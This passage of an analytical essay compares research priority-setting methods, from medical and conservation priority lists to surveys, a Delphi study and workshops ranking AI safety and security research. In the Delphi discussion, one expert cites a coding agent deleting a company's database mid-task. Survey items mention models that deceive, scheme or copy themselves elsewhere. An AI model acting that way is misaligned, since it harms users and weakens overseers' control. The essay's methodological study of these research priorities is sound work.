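The format produces an unranked catalogue, so it is best for finding neglected questions across a wide field. Alignment organisers could use it to generate candidates for a shorter, rated list.

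### What patients ask for and what researchers study

James Lind Alliance partnerships choose very different topics from the ones researchers study. Crowe and colleagues compared the 126 treatments mentioned in the first 14 partnerships' priorities with treatments in random samples of UK clinical trials registered between 2003 and 2012. The table uses the figures they corrected later in 2015.

| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
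|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, therapy, exercise, care services and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Companies mostly test drugs because drugs are profitable, but profit doesn't explain why non-commercial researchers test them twice as often as patients and clinicians ask for them. Crowe and colleagues suggest that drug trials are easier to design and interpret than trials of psychological therapy or changes to a service. Some questions may also never occur to researchers. The asthma partnership made breathing exercises a priority, which led to a funded trial. The respiratory researcher Stephen Holgate said the topic would never have emerged otherwise.

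The size of the gap is uncertain, because the samples did not match trials to the 14 partnerships' conditions. Those conditions included tinnitus, pressure ulcers and life after a stroke, for which patients may have more reason to ask about care than about drugs. Some relevant research also uses methods other than trials, so it does not appear in a trial registry. An earlier comparison avoided the mismatch in conditions by looking only at osteoarthritis of the knee, and also found that researchers favoured drugs more than patients and clinicians did.

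Researchers may be right when they disagree with patients about which questions matter. A patient with diabetes, for example, is unlikely to propose a question in basic cell biology that might one day lead to a cure. Their disagreement is a reason to ask both groups and keep their answers separate.

### What happened to the lists

The best-known follow-up in ecology concerns a list of 100 conservation questions from a 2008 workshop. Jucker, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, asked 222 conservation scientists and practitioners how relevant the questions still were. Each person scored ten randomly chosen questions, so each question received about 22 scores. The team measured research effort by estimating how many review articles published since 2009 dealt with each question.

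Relevance and effort had a weak positive correlation of 0.29. The team identified 21 questions with above-average relevance and below-average effort, many of them about freshwater ecosystems, society's relationship with nature, or whether conservation projects work. These topics are more informative than the number of questions, because the team split both measures at the midpoint, which would have put about 25 questions in that category if relevance and effort had been unrelated.

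The relevance scores were also biased, because respondents gave higher scores to topics they knew. Questions about new technology ranked last for both relevance and familiarity. Jucker and colleagues suspected that respondents had undervalued these questions because they knew little about them.

Jucker and colleagues also looked at why 229 papers had cited the original list. Seventy cited it to justify research on a particular topic, 104 to support a general remark about the importance of conservation, and 32 while drawing up their own lists. A list can therefore be cited much more often than it guides research.

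In medicine, Tatum's *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research* followed 525 priorities from James Lind Alliance top tens. Of these, 17% had led to funded research, or fewer than two per list. The share rises to 45% when looser kinds of follow-up are included, such as a funder's brief inviting proposals. Questions near the top of a list did better, as did those that specified a population, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome. Precise questions may attract money because applicants can see what to propose, or because they tend to concern treatments that funders already like.

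Money often goes to a few broad priorities. In *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) matched 452 British studies of childhood cancer, worth almost £113 million, to a partnership's 23 priorities. Of these studies, 365 aimed to find effective and kinder treatments. Five priorities received no funding, including a better hospital experience, which children had ranked first.

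Other follow-ups found similar gaps. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* found that only about 20% of clinical research on advanced kidney disease addressed the top ten priorities of patients on or near dialysis. *Mapping the gap* found that 24% of emergency care research from South Africa's Western Cape addressed the priorities people in the region had agreed on.

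In the most successful case, the same people chose the questions and did the research. A network of paediatric emergency researchers in the UK and Ireland published its priorities in 2015. According to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, multi-centre studies have since addressed most of them. The network had the staff and hospitals to carry out the studies itself, whereas a patient group has to persuade others to do them. But its members may also have listed studies they already planned to do.

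### Why later research does not prove that a list worked

Research on a listed question might have happened even if the question had not been listed. Experts tend to list topics that already interest them, and a new discovery can lead experts to vote for a topic and funders to support it. Jucker and colleagues could not tell whether researchers work hardest on the most pressing problems or come to regard well-studied problems as pressing.

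Interviews suggest that priority lists influence research less than they appear to. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 people who knew about 25 partnerships. Researchers tended to cite a top ten to strengthen the case for a study they already planned. Nobody reported that a researcher had changed plans to take up a priority or dropped a topic because it was not on a list. Some interviewees worried that applicants would present a favourite project as fitting a broadly worded priority. The sample was small and included only a few researchers, so it can't rule out such changes, but it shows why a count of matching grants is weak evidence of influence.

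The childhood cancer study illustrates two more problems. All 452 studies matched at least one priority, so the list was broad enough to cover whatever researchers chose to do. The count also began in January 2020, when the partnership was only starting to collect suggestions, so some of the grants predated the list.

A fair test needs an estimate of what would have happened without the list. Suppose papers on listed questions rise from 10 a year to 20, while papers on similar unlisted questions rise from 10 to 17. The list's estimated effect is then about three extra papers a year, not ten. Marie Curie, a British charity for end-of-life care, mapped research from 2014 against 83 palliative care questions, which gives a baseline from just before the top priorities appeared in 2015. A before-and-after comparison also needs unlisted questions, because funding for the whole field may have changed.

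Comparing questions just above and just below the cut-off at ten is a stronger test. Questions that finish ninth and tenth are probably much like those that finish eleventh and twelfth, so a large difference in later funding would probably be due to the list. If 17% of the questions just above the line led to funded research and 10% of those just below it did, one partnership would be too few to detect the difference, but 200 partnerships, with 400 questions on each side, would probably be enough. Alignment funders could run an even stronger test by drawing lots to decide which of several equally rated questions to advertise.

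One can also trace a list's effect on a single decision. The asthma trial is persuasive because a well-placed researcher said the topic had been overlooked and a funder then acted on it. Such cases show that lists can change research, but not how often they do.

Staley and colleagues found that whether priorities lead to research depends heavily on the work done after publication. One funder wrote a call for proposals without consulting the partnership, and worded it so badly that no one could write a suitable proposal. Some other calls drew little response because few researchers had the skills or the interest. The Lyme disease partnership could not recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group, and seven years later no British study had addressed its priorities. Many organisers had run out of money and energy by the time follow-up was needed, so a budget for a year of follow-up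 may be worth more than a second round of voting.

### What alignment can borrow

Alignment organisers could easily adopt several of these practices, such as publishing rankings by subgroup and showing the order before and after a workshop. About fifty scorers is a sensible target for a long list, provided they come from rival research agendas. The evidence check is harder to adopt because alignment has few systematic reviews and companies keep some results private. Organisers would have to search recent papers shortly before the vote and ask company staff to mark questions their employers may already have answered.

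Medicine also has outcome data. Health officials count newborn deaths, so researchers can eventually check whether a new treatment reduced them. Alignment researchers can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, but they can measure intermediate results. For example, they can train models to have hidden faults and see how often a new method finds them, track incidents involving AI systems, and record whether developers use the method. These measures help researchers understand ordinary failures, but a method that finds planted faults may miss those that arise on their own, and a fall in minor incidents may be weak evidence about rare disasters.

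Health researchers can express many kinds of harm in a common unit, the disability-adjusted life year, which adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with illness, weighted by severity. Alignment researchers have no agreed equivalent. Suppose answering one question would prevent a million deaths for certain, and answering another would reduce the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, the second answer would save 800,000 lives on average, so it ranks lower if only present people count and far higher if future generations count too. No scale can settle that disagreement, but organisers can ask for ratings under each of two or three stated measures of harm and start with the questions that rate highly under all of them.

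Patients are the hardest participants to replace when applying these methods to alignment. They know what their illness is like, but nobody has lived through a disaster caused by misaligned AI, and organisers can't survey future generations. The nearest substitutes are people who deal with AI failures, such as engineers who operate AI agents, security staff who respond to incidents, auditors and regulators. They may raise practical problems that researchers overlook, as asthma patients did with breathing exercises, though they will probably favour failures they have already seen. Members of the public could say how much weight to give to severe but unlikely harms, as outsiders can in the CHNRI method, and specialists could then score the technical questions.

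## Surveys and a Delphi study of AI specialists

Alignment lacks medicine's long record of priority-setting, but two recent exercises collected ratings from AI specialists on a large scale. In the winter of 2024–25, IAPS asked researchers which areas of technical work would do most to prevent severe harm. The following autumn, a team based mainly at MIT asked a larger panel which AI risks were most severe.

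### How IAPS ran its survey

Joe O'Brien, Jeremy Dolan and six colleagues started from the catalogue by Anwar and colleagues, discussed drafts with about 15 specialists, and produced a list of 105 research areas in 20 categories. They added topics from agent foundations, which Anwar and colleagues had left out, but excluded governance so that they would be comparing only technical work. Respondents later named 16 directions missing from the list.

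For each area, the team invited the first authors of the papers it had cited as examples, then added specialists it found through further reading and personal recommendations. It invited 515 researchers, and 53 (10.3%) answered. About half of those who described their jobs were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

Respondents chose one or more categories that matched their expertise, and each category took about ten minutes. They read a short description of each area in a category and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They could also skip an area or answer "don't know".

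The statement on importance was that "resolving the core challenges of this sub-area" and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The statement on tractability was that spending about $10 million more on the area over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on its underlying challenges. IAPS multiplied the two averages to get each area's promise score, out of 25.

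### What came out on top

The table shows the five highest-ranked areas and the sixth, which had far more raters.

| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
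| 3 | Testing whether models deceive, scheme, persuade people or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or previously unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

Respondents favoured work on measuring or monitoring models. IAPS counted six of the top ten areas as work on improving tests for dangerous capabilities.

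IAPS separately listed nine areas that respondents considered important but hard to advance with $10 million. Most concern security. Access control and interface hardening, which limits who and what can reach a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), had the largest gap between importance (4.75) and tractability (2.75). Supply-chain integrity scored 4.57 for importance and 3.00 for tractability. The list also includes preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere, and eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding information that a model has learned but its outputs don't reveal.

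Theoretical areas ranked low. The bottom three of the 76 areas all concern the mathematics of why deep learning works, though only three people rated each of them. The low rankings for agent foundations are based on more ratings. Decision theory ranked 53rd with ten raters, and embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, ranked 59th with eleven.

The two-year limit can't fully explain those results, because embedded agency also scored below average for importance, at 3.55, and the importance statement had no deadline. Hostility from outsiders can't fully explain them either, since the raters had chosen theory as a category that matched their expertise. But the raters disagreed with one another, and another topic in the category, building AI systems whose safety could be formally verified, had the widest spread of opinion in the whole survey.

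### How well the ranking stands up

The 53 experts who responded made 546 assessments, about ten each, or only five assessments per area. Yoshida and colleagues found a similar number of experts sufficient for a stable ranking, but in their exercise every expert received the whole list.

The top area's perfect importance score comes from only three people. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the average (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters) is 0.52 for the top area and 0.23 for the sixth. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(0.52² + 0.23²), or about 0.57. The actual difference is 5.00 − 4.38 = 0.62, only about 1.1 standard errors. If the two areas were equally important, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

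One more respondent could have changed which area ranked first. If a fourth person had rated the top area's importance at 3, its average importance would have fallen to 4.50 and its promise score to 19.13, level with fifth place. The same extra rating would have lowered the sixth area's score by only about 0.3 points.

A common remedy is to pull the scores of items with few ratings towards the overall average. The 76 ranked areas average about 3.8 for importance and 3.5 for tractability. Adding four imaginary ratings at those levels to every area moves oversight of AI agents into first place (17.6) and detecting hidden abilities into second (17.5). The area originally ranked first drops to third (16.7), and testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers falls from second to eighth. The number of added ratings is arbitrary, but a funder who wants the best-supported choices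 should probably start with oversight of agents and the detection of hidden abilities.

Agreement on the latter was unusually strong. The published mean and variance fit only one set of importance ratings: seven 5s, eight 4s and one 3. All sixteen people rated its tractability at 4 or 5.

IAPS required at least three ratings on each criterion for an area to be ranked. A minimum of ten would have left only 13 of the 105 areas, and only two of those are in the published top fifteen.

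IAPS also departed from its own rule when it drew up that top fifteen. It described them as areas that averaged at least 4.0 on both criteria, but two scored lower on tractability: safety in multi-agent interactions (11th place, 3.86) and understanding how language models reason (12th, 3.50). The latter also appears on the list of areas that are important but hard. IAPS left out two areas that do meet the rule: transparency and communication between AI agents (16th) and aligning AI with several value systems at once (19th).

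### The areas with no rank

IAPS dropped 29 areas because fewer than three people had rated their importance or tractability. These included every area in fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. The team had spread its invitations fairly evenly across the categories, so the respondents were not a random sample of the people it invited. Fairness researchers may have seen little point in a survey that defined harm as at least 100 deaths or $10 billion, or they may have been busy over the holidays.

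Readers can easily mistake a missing rank for a low one. One of the dropped areas was testing whether models can automate AI research, the development that worried Alan Chan in Seoul. It received too few ratings to show whether specialists thought it a poor or an excellent investment.

The gaps also affect claims about whole categories. IAPS pointed out that all six areas of multi-agent research finished in the top 30 out of 105, but only 76 areas had a rank. Each of the six averages came from between four and seven people, probably much the same people each time, so their shared enthusiasm could have raised all six.

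Because respondents chose their categories, the ranking largely compares one group's opinion of its field with another group's opinion of a different field. IAPS let them choose partly to make any bias towards their own work more uniform, since everyone would be rating fields they knew. That works only if specialists in every field inflate their scores by similar amounts, and experiments on grant reviewers have found bias in both directions. The survey was anonymous, so IAPS couldn't check whether they did. It suggested asking future respondents for their areas of expertise and including the answers in the analysis.

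Of the survey's 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or more on both criteria. This is weaker evidence of broad optimism than IAPS took it to be. Someone who rates ten areas, with a one-in-three chance of scoring each that highly, has a 98% chance of scoring at least one that highly. About 52 of 53 respondents would therefore do so even if they thought most areas unpromising.

On its summary page for funders, IAPS recommends tests for dangerous capabilities, along with work on oversight and multi-agent systems, as areas with "strong expert consensus". The page doesn't give the number of raters, and only three or four people rated each of the tests in the top five.

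A shorter list would make better use of the same effort. If the 53 respondents had made their 546 assessments on 30 areas, each area would have had about 18 raters. Organisers could first ask a few specialists to cut the catalogue to that length, then assign some areas to each respondent so that every area is rated.

### How the wording shaped the result

The tractability statement puts long-term work at a disadvantage. Suppose that in one area, $10 million would achieve a tenth of what is needed within two years, with measurable results. In a second area, $50 million over six years would solve the problem, but most of the first $10 million would go on equipment and hiring. The second area offers twice as much progress per dollar, yet a respondent who reads the statement carefully should agree with it for the first area and disagree for the second.

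Access control came 44th in the published ranking, with a promise score of 13.06. If respondents had had a larger programme in mind and rated its tractability 4.25, its score would have been 20.19, level with third place.

IAPS acknowledged this effect and defended the wording. It wanted to tell funders what the next modest grant could achieve, which a question about solving a grand challenge would not have done. It also thought fixed amounts would give people from different backgrounds a common standard, and noted that nuclear regulators use numerical limits on the risk of death in a similar way. Its separate list of hard problems and its recommendation of larger security programmes over two to five years partly make up for the short horizon.

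This is a good defence for a foundation with $10 million to spend, but a government with a larger budget would learn more from the list of hard problems than from the main ranking. Asking about tractability at two budgets, such as $10 million over two years and $100 million over six, would serve both funders but require one more answer per area.

The word "measurable" may also have favoured certain areas. Someone who builds a new test for dangerous abilities can show it to a funder after two years, while a theorist may have made as much progress but have nothing to count. The preference for evaluation over theory could therefore partly reflect how the question was worded.

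The importance statement has similar problems. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that the work would significantly reduce severe harm, so their answers reflect confidence as well as the size of the benefit. Someone who is certain that one area would prevent a few disasters with 200 deaths each can give it a 5, yet they may give a 4 to an area they think would probably reduce the risk of human extinction. A panel concerned mainly with extinction would need a different statement.

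### A three-round study of AI risks

The Delphi study that Slattery announced had a larger panel, with 272 experts from 37 countries. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report that they emailed people from a database they had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a public form for volunteers, and approached others through professional networks. They could track the response only for the first two channels, where 163 of 826 invited experts (20%) completed the survey. Candidates needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions.

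MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, mentions that participants included risk managers at financial firms, staff of the Korean and British AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers. They were therefore a broader group than the IAPS respondents, though 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues.

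The panel rated 24 kinds of risk, from privacy loss to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments added no further protections, and once assuming that they added "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. The top level, catastrophic harm, included more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or damage to civilisation on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. Experts also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it.

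The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. After each of the first two, experts received charts of the group's ratings, each other's anonymous comments and a summary of those comments, and could revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. Experts rated only risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Even the smallest group was twice the size of the largest in the IAPS survey.

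| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new protections (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

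The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states releasing unsafe systems because they are racing one another. Without new protections, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic protections, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: three from the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

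The larger groups of raters didn't distinguish between the leading risks. The first three have the same average severity, and the intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap. The count of 18 is also uncertain, because the interval for false information extends below 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions of the levels could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

### What counts as a catastrophe

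The 10% figures cover large financial losses as well as deaths, though readers could easily mistake them for the chance of mass death. One expert argued that AI-assisted scams already exceeded the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year ($100 billion over five years). By that reasoning, a catastrophe from fraud is nearly certain, even if nobody dies.

Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost $100,000 in earnings, their losses would total $100 billion even if society were better off overall. A third asked whether to measure harm against a world without AI. The answer matters for a biased medical algorithm, for example, because the test that would replace it might also fail some patients.

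The scale treats $100 billion and a million deaths as the same level of harm, or $100,000 per death. The IAPS definition pairs $10 billion with 100 deaths, or $100 million per death, a thousand times as much. Neither team meant to set a price on a life, but the ratios affect which risks meet the threshold because of financial losses and which because of deaths. Organisers could avoid this by asking about deaths and financial losses separately.

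An average probability can also hide how much experts disagree. If nine experts out of ten give a risk a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the tenth gives it 90%, the average is 10.8%, even though most of the panel would consider the risk small. Publishing the median as well as the mean would help with decisions about research.

The panel ranked the risks differently when asked a simpler question, so a funder's list would depend on which question was used. Every expert saw all 24 risks and chose the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the panel. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th by severity. The researchers suggest that the experts may have been thinking of prominent risks outside their field, or of harms that the severity scale missed.

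### What moved between rounds

The main results are final ratings, but comments from the later rounds show why some experts changed their minds. One raised their severity scores for competitive dynamics after reading others' comments, reasoning that races lead to corner-cutting, which contributes to many other disasters. Another, after reconsidering lawsuits and bans, decided that some developers and deployers were more vulnerable to the effects of false information than they had first thought. A third moved developers of general-purpose AI from "highly" to "primarily" responsible for the loss of human autonomy, because these developers make the basic design choices.

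Others explained why they kept their positions. One still rated regulators as minimally responsible for fraud, comparing them to judges, who hold criminals to account but aren't responsible for crimes. The researchers chose the published comments for clarity and variety, so the comments show why people revised or kept their scores, but not how often they did either.

Some of the stability in the ratings may have come from the form. In the second and third rounds, the researchers pre-filled it with each expert's earlier answers to save time. A rating that an expert simply left alone would look the same in the data as one the expert had reconsidered and confirmed.

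Dropout can also look like growing agreement. Suppose 82 of 272 experts, or 30%, hold a minority view, and 40 of the 58 people who leave belong to that minority. The minority then falls to 42 of the remaining 214, or 20%, although nobody has changed their mind. The reported numbers of raters match the full panel of 272, so the results seem to include people who left early. Including them limits the problem, but their ratings would reflect less feedback than those of people who stayed. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so others can compare the first-round answers of those who stayed and those who left.

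### Where the experts still disagreed

For vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and a majority chose the median itself (over 60% according to the main text, over 50% according to the supplement). 81% of ratings reached consensus where the median vulnerability was 5, the highest level, but only 14% did where it was 3.

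The rule explains part of that difference. If the median is 5, at least half the answers must be 5s, so the second condition is nearly met already. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee this, because the answers can be spread across the scale with few at 3. Experts may well agree more about extreme cases, but the two percentages overstate how much more.

The typical expert expected substantial harm from most risks, but experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI welfare than about risks such as cybercrime, where they could start from past losses. After three rounds, the panel was still divided on the subjects closest to alignment.

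Part of the dispute over misalignment was about what the words meant. Some experts denied that AI systems have goals of their own. Another replied that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while carrying out a task is already pursuing a goal that conflicts with its user's. These experts could agree on every fact about the incident and still rate the risk differently. Others disagreed about what would happen. One expected that by 2030 models would complete tasks that take an engineer 40 to 80 hours, and so would be capable of sustained attacks on infrastructure. Another expected many small failures by narrow systems.

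The questionnaire worked badly for AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer. Its severity scale had no column for harm to an AI system, so the researchers asked experts to adapt the human rights column. Many found that difficult, and some rated harm to people instead. The researchers left the topic out of their main figures and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that experts thought it unimportant.

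More evidence may not resolve disagreement about responsibility. For example, whether a cloud provider should be held responsible for what its customers' agents do depends partly on one's view of fairness. A panel choosing research questions could sort its disputes by whether they stem from unclear wording, missing evidence or different values, and spend its discussion time on the first two.

### From risks to research questions

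The Delphi study ranks risks, and a severe risk may need legislation more than research. For power centralisation, the researchers suggest competition policy and labour protections, and a shortlist of technical questions would be of little use there. Even a risk with technical solutions, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, could justify work on testing models, training them to refuse, or protecting their weights, and the severity score gives no basis for choosing among these.

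The study also leaves out tractability. The two scenarios provide a rough substitute, since experts thought pragmatic protections would cut the chance of catastrophe from misalignment by about eight percentage points, to 9%, and from competitive dynamics by about ten, to 7%. But each expert had to imagine what the protections were, and a higher starting risk leaves more room for reduction. A reduction through existing methods also doesn't show what new research could add. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study on how effective and tractable different protections are.

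The Delphi study's ratings of importance can't be directly combined with the survey's ratings of tractability, because the two exercises rated different items. "Dangerous capabilities" is one risk in the Delphi study, while the survey has separate areas for testing weapons knowledge, cyberattack skills and deception. To combine them, someone would have to decide how much each area reduces each risk, and those decisions could affect the result more than the ratings do.

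### What the numbers leave out

A one-off survey is better at showing how far people agree before they influence one another. Sixteen IAPS respondents independently gave the detection of hidden abilities high marks. But a survey can't show why people differ. Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Their average was 3.43, which looks lukewarm, but nobody chose the middle of the scale. The published variance shows that their ratings were either 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 or 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1.

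A Delphi study would have asked those seven for their reasons and let each of them respond to the others'. Interviews can do part of this. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 specialists and found the field more divided on important questions than an outsider might think. When asked which research would most reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, six favoured mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse-engineering neural networks, while two spoke against it. Four favoured black-box evaluations, which test a model by its behaviour alone.

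Evan Hubinger argued that only interpretability could fully rule out deception, because researchers don't know how changes in training affect the chance of producing a deceptive model. Ajeya Cotra thought behavioural tests might provide 85% of what is needed, and that there might not be time for the breakthroughs interpretability requires. That exchange raises two questions for the seven raters: whether behavioural tests can be good enough, and how much time is left. Their answers could explain the split better than another round of scoring.

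The interviews also covered subjects that IAPS had excluded. When asked how AI safety work might prevent a catastrophe, seven people emphasised regulation and three wanted to slow AI development. In a survey limited to technical work, some of them might have given every area a modest score, with no way to explain why.

The counts mean little, because a person who didn't mention a topic hadn't necessarily rejected it. McLean's introduction, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, also explains that the questions changed gradually as participants commented on them. Changing the questions would be a serious flaw in a ranking, but it is useful when organisers are still working out what to ask.

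McLean asked people to imagine a world in which AI safety work had prevented a catastrophe, and to say what that work had done. Richard Ngo objected that this invites reckless answers, because a plan that works once in a thousand attempts and usually backfires is a valid reply if one assumes it worked. McLean agreed, but Ngo was the second-to-last person on the schedule, so the objection came too late. The MIT team found a similar problem before its first round, when it had six experts think aloud as they filled in a draft. It learned that its $10 billion threshold for catastrophe was too low and raised it to $100 billion.

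## Expert workshops that produced agendas in 2026

Workshops involve fewer people than surveys, but participants can add items, ask what a vague item means and hear why others disagree. How far the final list reflects their views depends on what the organisers do before and after the meeting. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, describes those steps in unusual detail. Irregular, an AI security company, and RAND, a research institute, led the project, and their methods appendix includes enough figures for readers to check much of the arithmetic.

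### From five interviews to 68 projects

The researchers invited 30 senior people to scoping interviews and spoke to five: two from governments, two from non-profits and one from industry. Each interview lasted about an hour. Two researchers went through the notes for recurring themes, which helped them draw up a list of 60 possible projects.

The 14 workshop participants saw the list of 60 projects from the interviews before they brainstormed. After the researchers merged duplicates, the final list had only 68 projects, so the interviews probably shaped most of what the workshop could choose from. Brainstorming aloud may also have limited the additions.

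Participants then rated each project's importance from 1 to 5 on their own, leaving blanks where they wished, before explaining their reasoning in small groups. Rating first gave a persuasive colleague less chance to sway the scores, although the participants had already spent a session brainstorming together. The appendix describes no second round of rating, so any serious flaw pointed out in the final discussion would not have changed the ranking.

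Seven other experts, out of about 20 invited, scored how much effort each project would take. They did this in individual video calls, where a facilitator could clarify definitions but not offer opinions. Using separate groups was a good precaution, because a participant who was keen on a project couldn't also give it a low effort score.

Finally, two researchers searched for work on each project from roughly the past five years. They excluded student projects and hackathon demonstrations, and counted an effort only if it was aimed at that specific project and was large enough to make substantial progress.

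### What a 5 was worth

Before averaging the ratings, the researchers converted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions participants had seen beside each number. This may have been the right choice, since some security projects could easily be ten times as valuable as others, and a plain five-point scale wouldn't show that. But the appendix doesn't reproduce the descriptions, so readers can't tell whether someone who ticked 5 meant "ten times as important as a 4".

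The conversion can reverse the ranking of two projects. Suppose three of ten experts give one project a 5 and the other seven give it a 3, while all ten give a second project a 4. The second project has the higher plain average, 4.0 to 3.6. After conversion, the first scores (3 × 100 + 7 × 1)/10 = 30.7 and the second scores 10, even though seven of the ten experts rated the second higher.

Something similar happened in the actual ranking. For each of the four projects that scored highest on importance, only one set of ratings fits both the average and the standard deviation in the appendix:

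| Project | 5s | 4s | 3s | 2s | Plain average | Converted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4.00 | 46.89 |
| Sharing intelligence with AI companies | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 4.33 | 46.75 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4.25 | 46.00 |
| Confidential computing | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4.36 | 42.73 |

The project in first place has the lowest plain average of the four, and six of the 20 projects scored in the appendix have higher plain averages. A 4 adds so little to the converted average that it is close to the percentage of raters who gave a 5, which is 44% for the deterrence strategy and 36% for confidential computing. The ranking therefore mostly measures how many raters were enthusiastic about each project.

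The top ten's membership is more reliable than its order. Nine of the ten stay in the top ten if the same 20 projects are ranked by plain average, although some of the 48 other projects might also have got in. The order could easily have been different. Only nine people rated the deterrence strategy, and the standard error of its converted average is about 16 points, more than the 12 points between first place and tenth. If a tenth person had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third.

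The main tables show disagreement as a colour, from white for none to red for the maximum. The researchers calculated it from the original 1–5 ratings because, they reasoned, standard deviations on the converted scale look alarming even when experts differ only between 4 and 5. This fairly describes how far the experts disagreed, but it makes the ranking look more stable than it is, because differences between 4 and 5 are what move projects up or down. The appendix gives both sets of standard deviations.

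### How effort and existing work reorder the list

The researchers calculated a second ranking with this formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+1" stands for the new project that a funder might start. If five groups already work on a problem, the formula assumes that a sixth group would contribute one-sixth of the value. A project with an importance of 30 and an effort of 5 therefore scores 6 if nobody is working on it, 3 if one group is, and 1 if five are.

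Dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness recovers the bottom half of the formula:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (existing efforts + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub for security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 | about 4 |
| Assessment and auditing protocols | 36.83 | 1.74 | about 21 |
| Specifications for red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 18.00 | 1.27 | about 14 |
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | about 260 |
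| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | roughly 2,000 |

Among the 20 projects with published scores, importance varies about fivefold and cost-effectiveness more than a hundredfold, so the cost-effectiveness ranking depends mostly on effort and existing work. The resource hub ranked first on cost-effectiveness even though it had the lowest importance score of the 20.

Even that low importance score depends almost entirely on one person's rating. Twelve people rated the hub, and the published figures are consistent with one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. The 5 contributes 8.33 of the 8.75 points. If that person had given a 4, the hub's importance would have been 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness 0.33, and it would have dropped out of the top ten.

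The appendix leaves out the effort scale, which makes the second ranking harder to assess. The scale can't have run from 1 to 5 unless confidential computing had hundreds of existing efforts, so the researchers presumably used a much wider range. The choice of range could affect the order as much as the experts' opinions did.

The score is also sensitive to the count of existing efforts when that count is low. The first effort that the researchers find halves a project's score, while going from ten to eleven lowers it by only 8%, so deciding whether one borderline programme is big enough to count can change the score a lot. Missing secret work can also inflate the score. If researchers find one public effort and miss four inside companies, they divide by two instead of six, and the project looks three times as cost-effective as it should. The researchers acknowledged that they could see only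 public work, and made informal inquiries to reduce the gap.

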